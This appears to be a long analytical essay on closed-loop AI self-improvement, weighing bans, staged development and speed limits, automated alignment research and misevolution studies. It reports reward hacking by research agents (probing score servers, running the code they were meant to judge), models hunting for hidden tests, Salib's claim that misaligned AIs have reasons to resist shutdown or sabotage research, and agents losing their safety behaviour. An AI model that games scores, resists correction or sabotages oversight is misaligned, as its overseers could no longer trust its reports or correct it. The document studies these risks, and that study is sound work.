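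Solving alignment would not satisfy every opponent. Cohen would relax his proposed ban, because he bases it on the lack of any way to tell safe agents from dangerous ones. Adewumi and colleagues would still object, because some of their arguments, such as the loss of jobs, apply equally to a system that does exactly what its owner intends. Aguirre expects AGI to concentrate power and provoke conflict between states even if it obeys its makers perfectly.

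## The case for closing the loop in stages, with safeguards

Aguirre considers a ban worthwhile even though it would slow medical progress. Developers who want to close the loop in stages give that delay more weight. They also argue that people learn to align AI systems by building them and correcting their faults, and that AI will have to do much of the alignment research because people can't do it fast enough.

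### What developers expect to gain

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, began his career as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014, convinced that it would become the best way to speed up the search for better treatments for major diseases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he predicted that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people would die during a ten-year ban of illnesses that AI would have cured. But his prediction is about AI in general, and most of the proposed bans would allow a drug-discovery model with fixed weights, because it is an open-loop system. The medical argument therefore supports closed-loop systems only to the extent that closing the loop would bring cures sooner.

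In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison with rolling dice, where the odds are fixed, and thinks the right choices can make the risk "very small". He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible.

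Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, but he doubts that good engineering and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence.

The best evidence for learning by building comes from faults that nobody foresaw. Theory predicts that a system will exploit its score, but Cursor had to deploy Composer to users to discover that the model would do so by breaking its own tool calls. A company that waited for a complete theory of alignment would have to develop it without such observations. The argument assumes that faults appear while developers can still fix them, which the opponents question in their fourth premise. The developers respond that they would work in stages, beginning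 with systems weak enough for people to undo the damage and allowing more autonomy as the evidence improves.

### Learning from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton make the technical case for closed-loop learning in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They argue that systems trained on human writing are running out of good new material, and that such writing can't contain discoveries nobody has made yet. One of their examples is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

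Silver and Sutton want agents that learn continuously for months or years and take their rewards from measurable effects in the world. A health agent, for instance, could use its owner's resting heart rate, sleep and step count. The owner asks to get fitter, and a neural network combines the measurements into a reward:

r = R(x; θ)

x stands for the measurements and θ for the network's settings, which determine how much each measurement counts. The agent changes its behaviour to raise r. Meanwhile, θ is adjusted according to how satisfied the owner is with the results, so a small amount of human feedback guides a large amount of independent learning.

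They claim that such an agent could be safer than a fixed one because it could detect that its behaviour was causing people concern or distress and change course. A fixed system would carry on until somebody intervened. Feedback could also correct a badly chosen reward. In their version of the paperclip story, signs of human concern change the reward before the machine has used up the Earth's resources. Worley draws nearly the opposite lesson from the paperclip story, because he trusts the person who improves an open-loop system more than the feedback that improves a closed-loop one.

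Silver and Sutton's argument depends on what the agent learns from a complaint. Suppose the health agent's training plan injures its owner, who complains. The agent could reduce the complaints by easing the plan or by persuading the owner that the pain is normal, and either would raise a reward that depends on complaints. Adjusting θ doesn't solve this, because the owner's satisfaction is also a proxy measure that the agent can influence. Composer's needless questions were a milder case of the same problem. Silver and Sutton accept that their method doesn't guarantee alignment, and that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in.

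Supporters of a staged approach also expect the physical world to slow these systems down, since a drug trial takes time no matter how capable the system that designed the drug. That should hold for medicine, but it is less reassuring for AI systems that build their successors, because most of that work happens on computers.

### Automated alignment research on problems with a score

AI is already speeding up work on new models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). If safety research continues at human speed, it will fall behind. Anthropic has therefore tested whether its models can do some of that research.

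In an April 2026 experiment described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the open research problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main test, the weaker and stronger models had to predict which of two chatbot replies was preferred. The weaker model was a small language model, and the stronger one was about eight times larger.

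Wen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

PGR = (student's accuracy using the method − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy after training on correct answers − teacher's accuracy)

A score of 0 means the student did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. In a hypothetical case where the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student that learned from correct answers is right 80% of the time, a score of 0.23 would mean 64.6% accuracy and a score of 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

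Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours. They cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

The difference between 0.97 and 0.23 exaggerates the agents' advantage as researchers. The two people were tuning methods from earlier papers, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, which made it likely that some of their best scores were partly luck. Wen and colleagues therefore tested the best method on mathematics and coding problems that had not been used to develop it. It worked on both, but another of the agents' methods worked only on mathematics.

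People also helped by giving each agent a different, loosely described direction to explore. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made slower progress.

Moving from small models to a commercial one went badly. When Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4.0 using Anthropic's production training system, the score improved by half a point, which was within the noise. This method had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, so the trial doesn't show how the 0.97 method would have done. The method relied on the strong model already clearly preferring one of two answers, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to correct the teacher's mistakes. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured the preferences poorly, because they tried only the simplest way of asking. They also note that the agents tend to exploit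 features of the particular models and data they work on.

The agents sometimes cheated. The scoring server returned only an overall score, but agents extracted the answers they were least sure of by changing a single prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. In the coding task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge, which made both the teacher and the student unnecessary. The researchers had not predicted these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found others. This supports the developers' claim that some faults appear only when the system is run. It also means that an automated alignment researcher can have the same fault it is meant to fix.

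### Ten measurable failures

In August, Chen Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner extended the approach in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* to ten faults that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each fault, Claude searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model, tested it and tried again. The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed, so a rise from 40 to 70 out of 100 would count as half. They rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and they forbade Claude to copy its own good behaviour into the model.

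Anthropic reports that Claude's methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. The best ones also worked on tests Claude had not seen during its research and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse than Claude under the same rules. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while six researchers averaged 20%. But Claude's best method beat the best human proposal by only 20%. The researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run and learned from each score, so much of the difference may come from feedback. Even so, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that starting from the researchers' ideas did not improve Claude's results.

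The August work also included a more successful trial on a commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 was assigned to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had tried more than 50 methods and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The best method used just over 2,000 training examples. This is some evidence against Aguirre's view that a weaker AI can't align a stronger one, although people had chosen the benchmarks that defined success.

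Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a closed-loop system would undergo after its correction. The company also had Claude Opus 4.8 check the agents' written reasoning for signs of cheating in about 1,600 records of their work. It found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4%. Anthropic thinks the check caught most cases, but warns that future models may not reveal their intentions in their written reasoning.

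### Research that nobody can score

An agent whose results can be scored reliably can make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas. Choosing between untested ideas is a different skill. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures it by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers preferred. These researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the benchmark kept only the judgements they felt strongly about. That left 92 pairs, and Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would agree with the answers 77% of the time.

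The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. With so few pairs, guessing would do that well about one time in 25.

A model that disagrees with the researchers might be right. Wen and colleagues question whether automated research needs taste, because several ideas they expected to fail turned out well. If experiments take few resources, an agent can try everything and keep what works.

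That reply depends on being able to recognise which ideas work. Suppose one idea in a hundred is good and an agent tries 150 of them. It has a 78% chance of finding at least one good idea (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰), and an accurate test will pick it out. But if the only test is a reviewer who accepts every good idea and one in ten bad ones, the reviewer will accept about 16 ideas, of which only one or two are good. Running more agents will produce more good ideas, but the number of bad ideas the reviewer accepts will grow in the same proportion.

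Important parts of alignment research have no accurate test. For example, researchers have no established way to check whether a dozen good benchmark results justify trusting a new model, or whether the benchmarks measure the right thing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even AI agents that don't sabotage the research could produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor other agents detect. Developers would then believe they had aligned the next model when they had not. A failure they noticed would be less dangerous, because they would know not to proceed.

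In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) says the bottleneck is turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which of them matter. Writing in March, he thought AI was unlikely to replace human judgement in this work within 18 months. Wen and colleagues largely agree about the bottleneck, and expect researchers to spend less time running experiments and more time designing measurements that agents can safely optimise. Their agents haven't yet found a general solution to their April problem, but they hope one would let weak supervisors train strong models for research that has no score, which would remove much of the objection.

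### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei doesn't propose to close the outermost loop completely. He describes AI's part in building AI as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models to write code that filters data or makes calculations on chips more efficient. At the other, models would build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let them do this. He also thinks AI may soon be capable of it, and wants the law to set a limit before then.

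Amodei's outline for American legislation has five principles. Companies would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, because a model can do harm inside a company before any customer sees it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block training as well as release. Evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as an employee. A speed limit would stop the loop from closing completely. Finally, the law would hold back models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

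The speed limit would be a waiting period. After training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve the capabilities of later models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. Safety and security teams may use the new model during that time (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). This gives defensive work a head start, but that work is hard to separate from work on capabilities. The April agents were looking for a way to supervise stronger models, and any method that succeeds also makes the model being supervised more accurate, and therefore more capable.

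Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the long first phase of training, for its next frontier model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that he will extend it if safety and security have not improved enough by then. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is meanwhile moving more than 100 technical staff from capability teams to projects such as alignment. Anthropic has also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

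*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much time these measures would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development.

| Measure | What has to wait | What ends the wait | Lifland's median estimate of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14 days | Capability research using the new model | The calendar | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research |
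| 60 to 90 days, proposed for law | The same, at every frontier developer | The calendar, unless an agency extends it | 2 months to full automation of AI research |
| Pretraining delay | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Amodei's satisfaction with progress, in January at the earliest | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence if companies applied them to every new AI model throughout the period of rapid progress. They estimated a delay of 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. The total delay is longer than a single wait because each new AI model has its own, but it remains modest because researchers keep working with the previous one, which is only slightly worse.

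Those figures fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the September proposal to slowing the car from 90 to 50 kilometres per hour. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changes the lower speed from 50 to 85. Lifland is more positive and values the 14 days partly as practice in using this kind of limit. But he thinks learning to align superintelligence will take many years, even with AI's help, and would rather pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate a longer slowdown.

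### What developers could learn while they wait

Fourteen days is long enough for a good deal of automated testing. Sonnet 5 took 60 hours to correct the early version of Opus 4.8, so a developer could run five such projects in a row in that time, and many more in parallel. Developers could also look for rare faults. If a fault occurred independently in one task in a thousand, about 3,000 tasks would give a 95% chance of seeing it, and a large company could run that many in an afternoon.

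Some faults take time to appear, and running more copies of a model doesn't make them appear sooner. An agent that goes wrong only after collecting a month of memories will look healthy for the whole 14 days, unless its developers can simulate the month at higher speed. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, lists memory, long tasks and large groups of agents as areas where problems take longer to surface. It proposes a wait that starts at 10 days and may rise to 90. The proposal is also stricter than Amodei's, since it would forbid all internal use except safety testing. The wait would start when the company gave an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, so that the company couldn't test one version and then deploy another.

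A wait of 60 to 90 days would let a developer observe agents as they accumulate weeks of memory, and give outside evaluators time to repeat the developer's tests. Researchers could also use the time to run an experiment missing from the August study. They would correct a model, train it extensively on other tasks and check whether the correction lasted. Developers need that result before they let a model keep learning without review.

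The pretraining delay gives Anthropic time to protect the weights from theft and improve its training methods. Careful training can prevent faults that later tests would otherwise have to catch. Anthropic can't study the next model during the delay, because that model doesn't exist yet.

A longer wait won't expose a model that behaves well because it recognises a test, since it can pass on the ninetieth day as easily as on the first. To learn more from the extra time, developers would need better ways to examine what happens inside a model. The 14-day rule also ends on schedule whatever the tests show, even if they are unfinished, so keeping the model out of capability research after that would require a separate decision. Anthropic has, however, attached a condition to pretraining, which will wait beyond January if Amodei is not satisfied.

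## The case that the closed loop is the wrong thing to fear

The proposed bans and Amodei's speed limit are both based on the assumption that danger grows as people leave the loop. Critics doubt this for several unrelated reasons. Control engineers point out that closed loops have run factories for decades. Some researchers argue that people and institutions will decide how fast AI changes the world, however quickly it improves. One legal scholar thinks that an AI able to improve itself would have good reason not to. Few of these critics consider AI harmless, but most want governments and developers to worry about something other than the loop.

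### How a controller runs a furnace

Reynolds objected that closed loops already run much of industry, and his main example was model predictive control. Engineers at Shell first applied their version of it in 1973. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, counted more than 4,600 applications that suppliers had reported by the end of 1999. Oil refining accounted for 67% of those they could classify.

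Suppose a refinery furnace has to heat oil to 350 degrees, and the controller can adjust only the fuel valve. Once a minute, it goes through these steps:

1. It reads the oil's temperature, the valve's position and any disturbance it can measure but not change, such as the temperature of the incoming oil.
2. It compares the reading with its own prediction. If its model of the furnace predicted 348 degrees and the thermometer shows 346, it lowers its next predictions by two degrees.
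3. It checks which instruments and valves are available.
4. It calculates a series of future valve moves that should bring the oil to 350 degrees.
5. It makes only the first move, and a minute later it starts again with new readings.

In a simplified version with one temperature and one valve, the fourth step finds the moves that minimise

J = Σ(ŷⱼ − r)² + λ Σ(Δuᵢ)²

subject to 20 ≤ uᵢ ≤ 80 and −2 ≤ Δuᵢ ≤ 2

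Here ŷⱼ is the predicted temperature j minutes ahead, r is the target, uᵢ is the valve's opening as a percentage, and Δuᵢ is the change in that opening from one minute to the next. Engineers choose λ to discourage abrupt moves. Commercial controllers solve larger versions of this problem, and the largest in the survey had 603 outputs and 283 inputs.

A large enough temperature error can outweigh λ, but the two limits on the second line hold regardless of the rest of the calculation. If a faulty model called for opening the valve by 30 points at once, the controller could open it by only two. A half-open valve would take at least 15 minutes to reach its upper limit of 80%, which would give the operators that long to notice the fault.

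Every product in the survey let engineers set hard limits on the size and speed of the controller's moves. Limits on the results, such as the oil's temperature, were mostly soft, meaning that the controller's calculation penalized crossing them but still allowed it. After a large disturbance, the permitted valve moves may not be enough to keep the temperature in range, and a hard temperature limit would then leave the calculation without a solution. Two of the products switched themselves off immediately if a critical measurement failed. Plants also have relief valves and emergency shutdown systems that work independently of the controller.

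This record is good evidence that closed loops can be safe, but it is narrower than Reynolds's comment implies. He described neural networks as a common part of these controllers, but Qin and Badgwell found only 93 applications, about 2%, that used nonlinear models of any kind, including neural networks. That share may have grown since 1999. More importantly, these controllers hardly learn. Engineers fit the model to data from tests on the plant, and the routine correction in the second step does not change the rest of the model. The precedent is therefore evidence against a moratorium on every autonomous system, but we can infer little from it about systems that rewrite their own rules for acting.

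### Whether an agent can have limits like these

Engineers can limit a valve's movement because its position is a number and they have measured what happens when it changes. A general-purpose agent acts through text and commands, which have no common scale. A command that deletes a company's database may be a few characters long, while a ten-thousand-line edit may only change the spacing.

Listing forbidden results is also difficult, because each rule prevents only a harm that somebody has already thought of. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), law professor Peter Salib imagines a powerful AI told to clean the dust from exactly one room. It might take apart everything in the room to avoid missing a speck. If its instructions protected the furniture, it might still use enormous resources repeatedly checking its work.

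Some factory limits carry over to AI agents. A developer can cap an agent's spending, restrict it to one folder or stop it when its monitoring system fails. Osogami's limit on the number of actions without human involvement resembles a factory's limit on how fast a valve can move. Such limits work best where harm is roughly proportional to the quantity they restrict. An agent that can spend at most £50 a day can't lose more than £350 a week through payments. But a cap of ten emails a day wouldn't stop an agent from sending everybody's passwords in one email.

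The furnace controller also can't get around its limits, because it can only send the plant a valve setting. An agent that writes code has many more options. Gui's coding models, for example, searched the disk for hidden tests when they could not solve a problem. The developer would have to enforce a spending cap at the bank, where the agent can't edit it.

The factory also has a version of the proxy-measure problem. Most of the controllers in the survey could not detect a sensor that gave wrong readings within its normal range. If the thermometer read ten degrees low, the controller would overheat the oil while its records showed the target temperature. But the controller's apparent success would not make the thermometer's error grow, whereas training can reinforce a reward hack.

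Learning is even harder to limit. A developer can restrict how much each update changes a model's weights, but has no equivalent of a plant test to show how much the model's behaviour will change as a result. Pointing to ordinary closed loops doesn't make a general-purpose agent safe, because its developers still have to write limits that cover its harmful actions and enforce them somewhere it can't reach.

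### People and institutions as the brake

Other sceptics focus on the society that would use these systems. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit social transformation more than the pace of progress in AI's abilities will. Two of them earlier set out a related view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet.

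Kapoor and his co-authors place themselves between two groups. The first expects superintelligence to overcome every practical obstacle. It includes many AI chief executives and, more surprisingly, some of the industry's fiercest critics, who therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. The second group treats existing professions and rules as fixed and wants technology to fit around them.

In medicine, for example, one side predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and the other replies that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues, who take the middle position, agree about the trials but ask whether drug testing could be made faster, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations.

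Some who make this case expect capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on aligning each one or keeping it from people who would misuse it. They would make society's resilience central to managing AI risks. A hospital that can restore its records after a cyberattack, for example, has some protection whichever model the attacker used.

The best reply is that institutions slow only the uses that need their permission. A new drug has to wait for a regulator, but malicious code and most AI research do not. When Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project during the British government's test, no hospital or ministry had to adopt the model first. An institution that takes ten years to adopt AI may take just as long to improve its defences. Kapoor and colleagues partly accept this, since they call for serious institutional reform. Their argument gives reasons to expect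 a slower transformation, but even on their account much of the danger remains, because society is unprepared.

### What the "self" is in self-improvement

In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Salvaggio (2026) asks in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* what the "self" would be in this process. An AI system includes a model, tools, instructions and a way to judge the results. When people say the system improves itself, they may mean that one of these parts changed while humans supplied the others.

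He focuses on how improvement is judged. Any improvement loop depends on a signal that can replace human judgement, and something has to revise that signal as the system changes. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Schmid similarly observes that current agents can edit their prompts and tools but can't redefine success. An open-ended system would also strengthen the test it has to pass, without learning to cheat it. Schmid finds little public evidence of systems doing this.

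Salvaggio attributes much of AI's recent progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. He accepts that the gains are real but doesn't think they show progress in the other abilities that exponential self-improvement would need.

An experiment from summer 2026 supports him. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had to design experiments, run them and interpret the results without seeing the papers, and the human researchers then graded the work. The agents could do the engineering, but they ignored feedback and persisted with approaches that had plainly failed. Kapoor and colleagues cite the same experiment as their first result, so the two essays don't provide independent evidence. They plan to repeat it as models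 improve, which is necessary because one round can't show whether the weakness will last.

Salvaggio also compares a closed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. Agents with the same training tend to produce similar ideas, and feeding those ideas back makes later ones even more alike. Wen and colleagues' agents also converged, but giving each one a loosely described direction kept them exploring. If so little outside input can keep a loop productive, the problem Salvaggio describes may delay closing the loop but not prevent it.

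His argument also does not address the risk from imperfect measures. A system that can't improve its test may still become very good at cheating it. If he is right, an intelligence explosion is less likely than many forecasters think, but a weaker closed-loop system could still do harm by pursuing a fixed score.

### Models have helped to build models for years

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, gives a simpler reason for calm in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). He points out, as Amodei does, that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. He says attempts to have models train and improve new systems have so far brought minor gains and no great creative leaps.

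Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, goes further and sees no real cause for concern. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, he says that the growing share of Anthropic's code written by AI shows a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". Other sceptics note that Anthropic published its warning days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public. The timing is a reason to check the company's figures, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

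In the ABC News report, Aguirre replies that AI works much faster than people, so research speeds up as AI does more of it. Anthropic says that Claude now leads 26% of its model research and development, meaning that, under human supervision, it can complete most of a task from a general instruction. If people still did a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could become at most ten times faster, and this limit would disappear only when they did none of it. A long history of partial automation therefore can't show what full automation would do.

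Some of this disagreement is about words. Two researchers at METR (2026) complain that different definitions of recursive self-improvement have caused a lot of confusion. If any help from an AI counts, Thickstun is right that it began years ago, and it has not caused a runaway process. If the AI must do the work with full autonomy, it hasn't happened yet, and the history he cites is of a process that people controlled. That history is a good reply to people alarmed by any use of AI in research, but not to people who oppose removing the last human checkpoint.

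### Why an AI might refuse to improve itself

Many accounts of AI catastrophe assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib challenges that assumption with the rest of the standard argument, which holds that a highly capable system could have almost any goal, that most goals give it reasons to gather resources and protect itself, and that giving it the intended goal is hard. These claims apply whether the creator is a human or an AI, so an AI that builds a more capable successor takes the same risk as people who build a more capable AI. Salib writes of an AI's "fears" and "reasons", but his argument applies to any system that acts as if it had them.

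An AI would not necessarily protect itself by copying its objective into its successor. Suppose an AI's training rewards it for each paper clip it makes. If it gives the successor the same rule, the successor gets rewards only for the paper clips that the successor makes, so the original has created a stronger competitor for metal.

The two could instead share the same reward, but training might still teach them different goals. The original might have learned to value bending wire, because that produced paper clips and earned rewards. Its successor might discover that casting is faster and learn to value casting. The successor would then make more paper clips while defeating the original's goal. The same could happen if the original retrained itself instead of building a separate machine.

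Researchers have observed this kind of mistaken learning. In one experiment Salib describes, an AI got rewards for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. The researchers then moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests. The AI kept collecting every key, although half were now useless.

Whether an AI would stop at this point depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk and aligning a successor with its own goals.

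| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Salib's initial estimate of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement, recognising risk, alignment | Improves itself at first, then pauses to solve alignment | Moderate |
| Self-improvement, alignment, recognising risk | Improves itself without pausing | High |
| Recognising risk first, then the others in either order | Waits until it can improve itself and align the result | Low |
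| Alignment first, then the others in either order | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects AI to recognise the risk first, because most people can understand it while only a few can improve the most advanced AI. He expects alignment to come last, since aligned systems are probably a small fraction of possible capable systems. If the AIs could decide, progress would then level off at roughly human ability, and people would have a chance to solve alignment first. He admits that the order could be different, but if alignment turned out to be easier than self-improvement, people would probably solve it soon too.

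### When the reasons for refusing disappear

An AI that places no value on its own survival could still have a reason to refuse to build a successor. The wire-bending machine has one if the successor would cast paper clips, because less wire would get bent whether or not the original survives. Salib's argument requires a lasting goal that the successor could frustrate. An agent that aims only to finish its current assignment has no such goal. If the assignment is to train a better model, it succeeds by building the successor.

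Salib agrees that an AI able to align its successors could improve itself safely, from its own point of view. But an AI might have reason to improve itself without completely solving alignment. If its developers were about to replace it and its goals had a 10% chance of surviving, it would do better to build a successor with a 30% chance of sharing them. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib himself says that developers tend to switch off or retrain misaligned systems, which then get almost nothing they want. He concludes that such systems have an incentive to escape or resist. By the same reasoning, they have an incentive to take risks with self-improvement.

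Some improvements would also carry less risk for the AI. For example, it could get faster chips without retraining its weights. Salib replies that building better hardware would take many actions in the physical world, giving people more chances to notice, and that even a large increase in speed might change how the system behaves. Both points make faster hardware less attractive without ruling it out.

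The most serious problem for Salib's argument is that a developer could make an AI help build its successor. A model that refused would be less useful, and the developer could retrain it until it complied. When Salib wrote, GPT-4 was a leading model, and he judged that it was not yet very good at machine-learning research. Claude now leads about a quarter of such work at Anthropic. Developers have been able to use AI to improve AI, perhaps because current models have no lasting goals for a successor to threaten, or because training has overridden any reluctance.

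Salib acknowledges that competition might lead people to push AI past human ability themselves. He suggests that a few capable AIs could prevent this by working together. They might corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code, damage their hardware or mislead them with false results. Anyone worried about losing control of AI would consider such sabotage a loss of control.

Salib's argument therefore gives a reason to think one route to disaster is less likely, in which an AI with its own lasting goals decides to improve itself. It offers little reassurance about the route in which a company orders the improvement and a compliant model carries it out. Salib also warns that people could build narrow systems that are good at improving AI but have no awareness of their own goals. He doesn't count their work as self-improvement, but he considers these systems a serious danger because they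 would have no reason to stop.

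## Does safe behaviour survive when a system learns without human correction?

A compliant model that improves itself on a company's orders could still be safe, as long as the good behaviour the company observed beforehand survives the learning. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this for four things a self-evolving agent can change about itself: its weights, memory, tools and workflow (the steps it follows to handle a task). They found problems with all four, though the evidence on tools is harder to interpret.

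### Weights

Absolute Zero is a training method in which a language model writes coding problems for itself and tries to solve them. A program runs the code to check the answers, and the model earns rewards for correct solutions and for setting problems it can learn from. People supply neither the problems nor the answers. Shao and colleagues gave harmful requests to four Qwen2.5 models before and after this training. The models were small by current standards, with 7 or 14 billion weights.

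All four models became less safe. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the smaller general-purpose model gave safe answers 64% of the time before training and 59.5% afterwards. The coding models' refusal rates for malware requests fell much further. The smaller coding model refused 50 of 160 requests before training and one afterwards. Its score on mathematics problems rose from 54% to 72.6% during the same training.

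The model generated its own training material, which consisted of ordinary coding problems with nothing harmful in them. Shao and colleagues took the correct solutions from one run and trained the original model to imitate them. The share of its answers that were safe fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with a fall to 63.5% after reinforcement learning. They suspect that the pressure to do well at the task weakens safety training. The comparison can't establish this, because both methods train the model to solve coding problems, but it does show that a model can become less safe without seeing harmful examples.

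SEAgent learns to use computer programs by practising on tasks that another model makes steadily harder. In a test of 140 risky situations, the share in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3% after this training. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites, but it fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. Part of the overall rise may reflect greater skill, since an agent that can finish more tasks can also finish more harmful ones. SEAgent's success on tasks in one code editor rose from 13% to 40.5%. Greater skill doesn't explain the whole rise, because the trained agent also carried out harmful instructions it had earlier refused.

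### Memory

Memory can have a similar effect even when the model's weights don't change. SE-Agent, a different system from SEAgent, solves software problems and records strategies that worked. Shao and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much larger model, for three rounds of practice on 50 problems. They then gave the model those memories and asked it for malware. The model refused 159 of 160 requests without the memories but only 87 with them. Successful attacks rose from one to 33, and the other 40 answers given with the memories were neither refusals nor successes.

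The prompt changed along with the memory. Before the practice, it described the model only as a helpful coding assistant. Afterwards, it also included an instruction to learn from earlier successes and use their strategies, which may account for some of the lost refusals.

An agent can also learn from its memory to chase a proxy measure. Pan and colleagues described the general problem in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). In one of their examples, an agent trying to increase engagement on Twitter rereads its earlier posts and makes the new ones more controversial. This increases both engagement and toxicity, without any change to the model's weights.

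Shao and colleagues produced a similar result with a simulated customer-service agent. Other agents played the customers and rated its replies, and it stored the ratings. For 50 rounds its behaviour was stable. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as the way to please customers. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. The Absolute Zero models declined gradually, so a developer watching their scores would have had some warning, but the service agent's earlier scores gave no sign of the collapse.

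To compare models, the researchers wrote 40 cases with misleading memories. In one, the agent's records show that refunds satisfied customers 99.5% of the time, while explaining the policy satisfied them only 2% of the time. When a customer asks about the exchange policy, the agent sends a refund. None of the seven models tested made unsafe choices without the memories, but with them GPT-5 made 14 in one run and Gemini 2.5 Pro made 39. In a case involving a person who had been shot, Gemini suggested deep breathing, while Claude Sonnet 4 told the person to go to hospital, even though that advice was rated badly in its records.

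The researchers wrote the memories, so these rates don't measure how often an agent's own experience would be so misleading. The refund simulation is better evidence on that point because the agent produced its bad lesson itself.

### Tools

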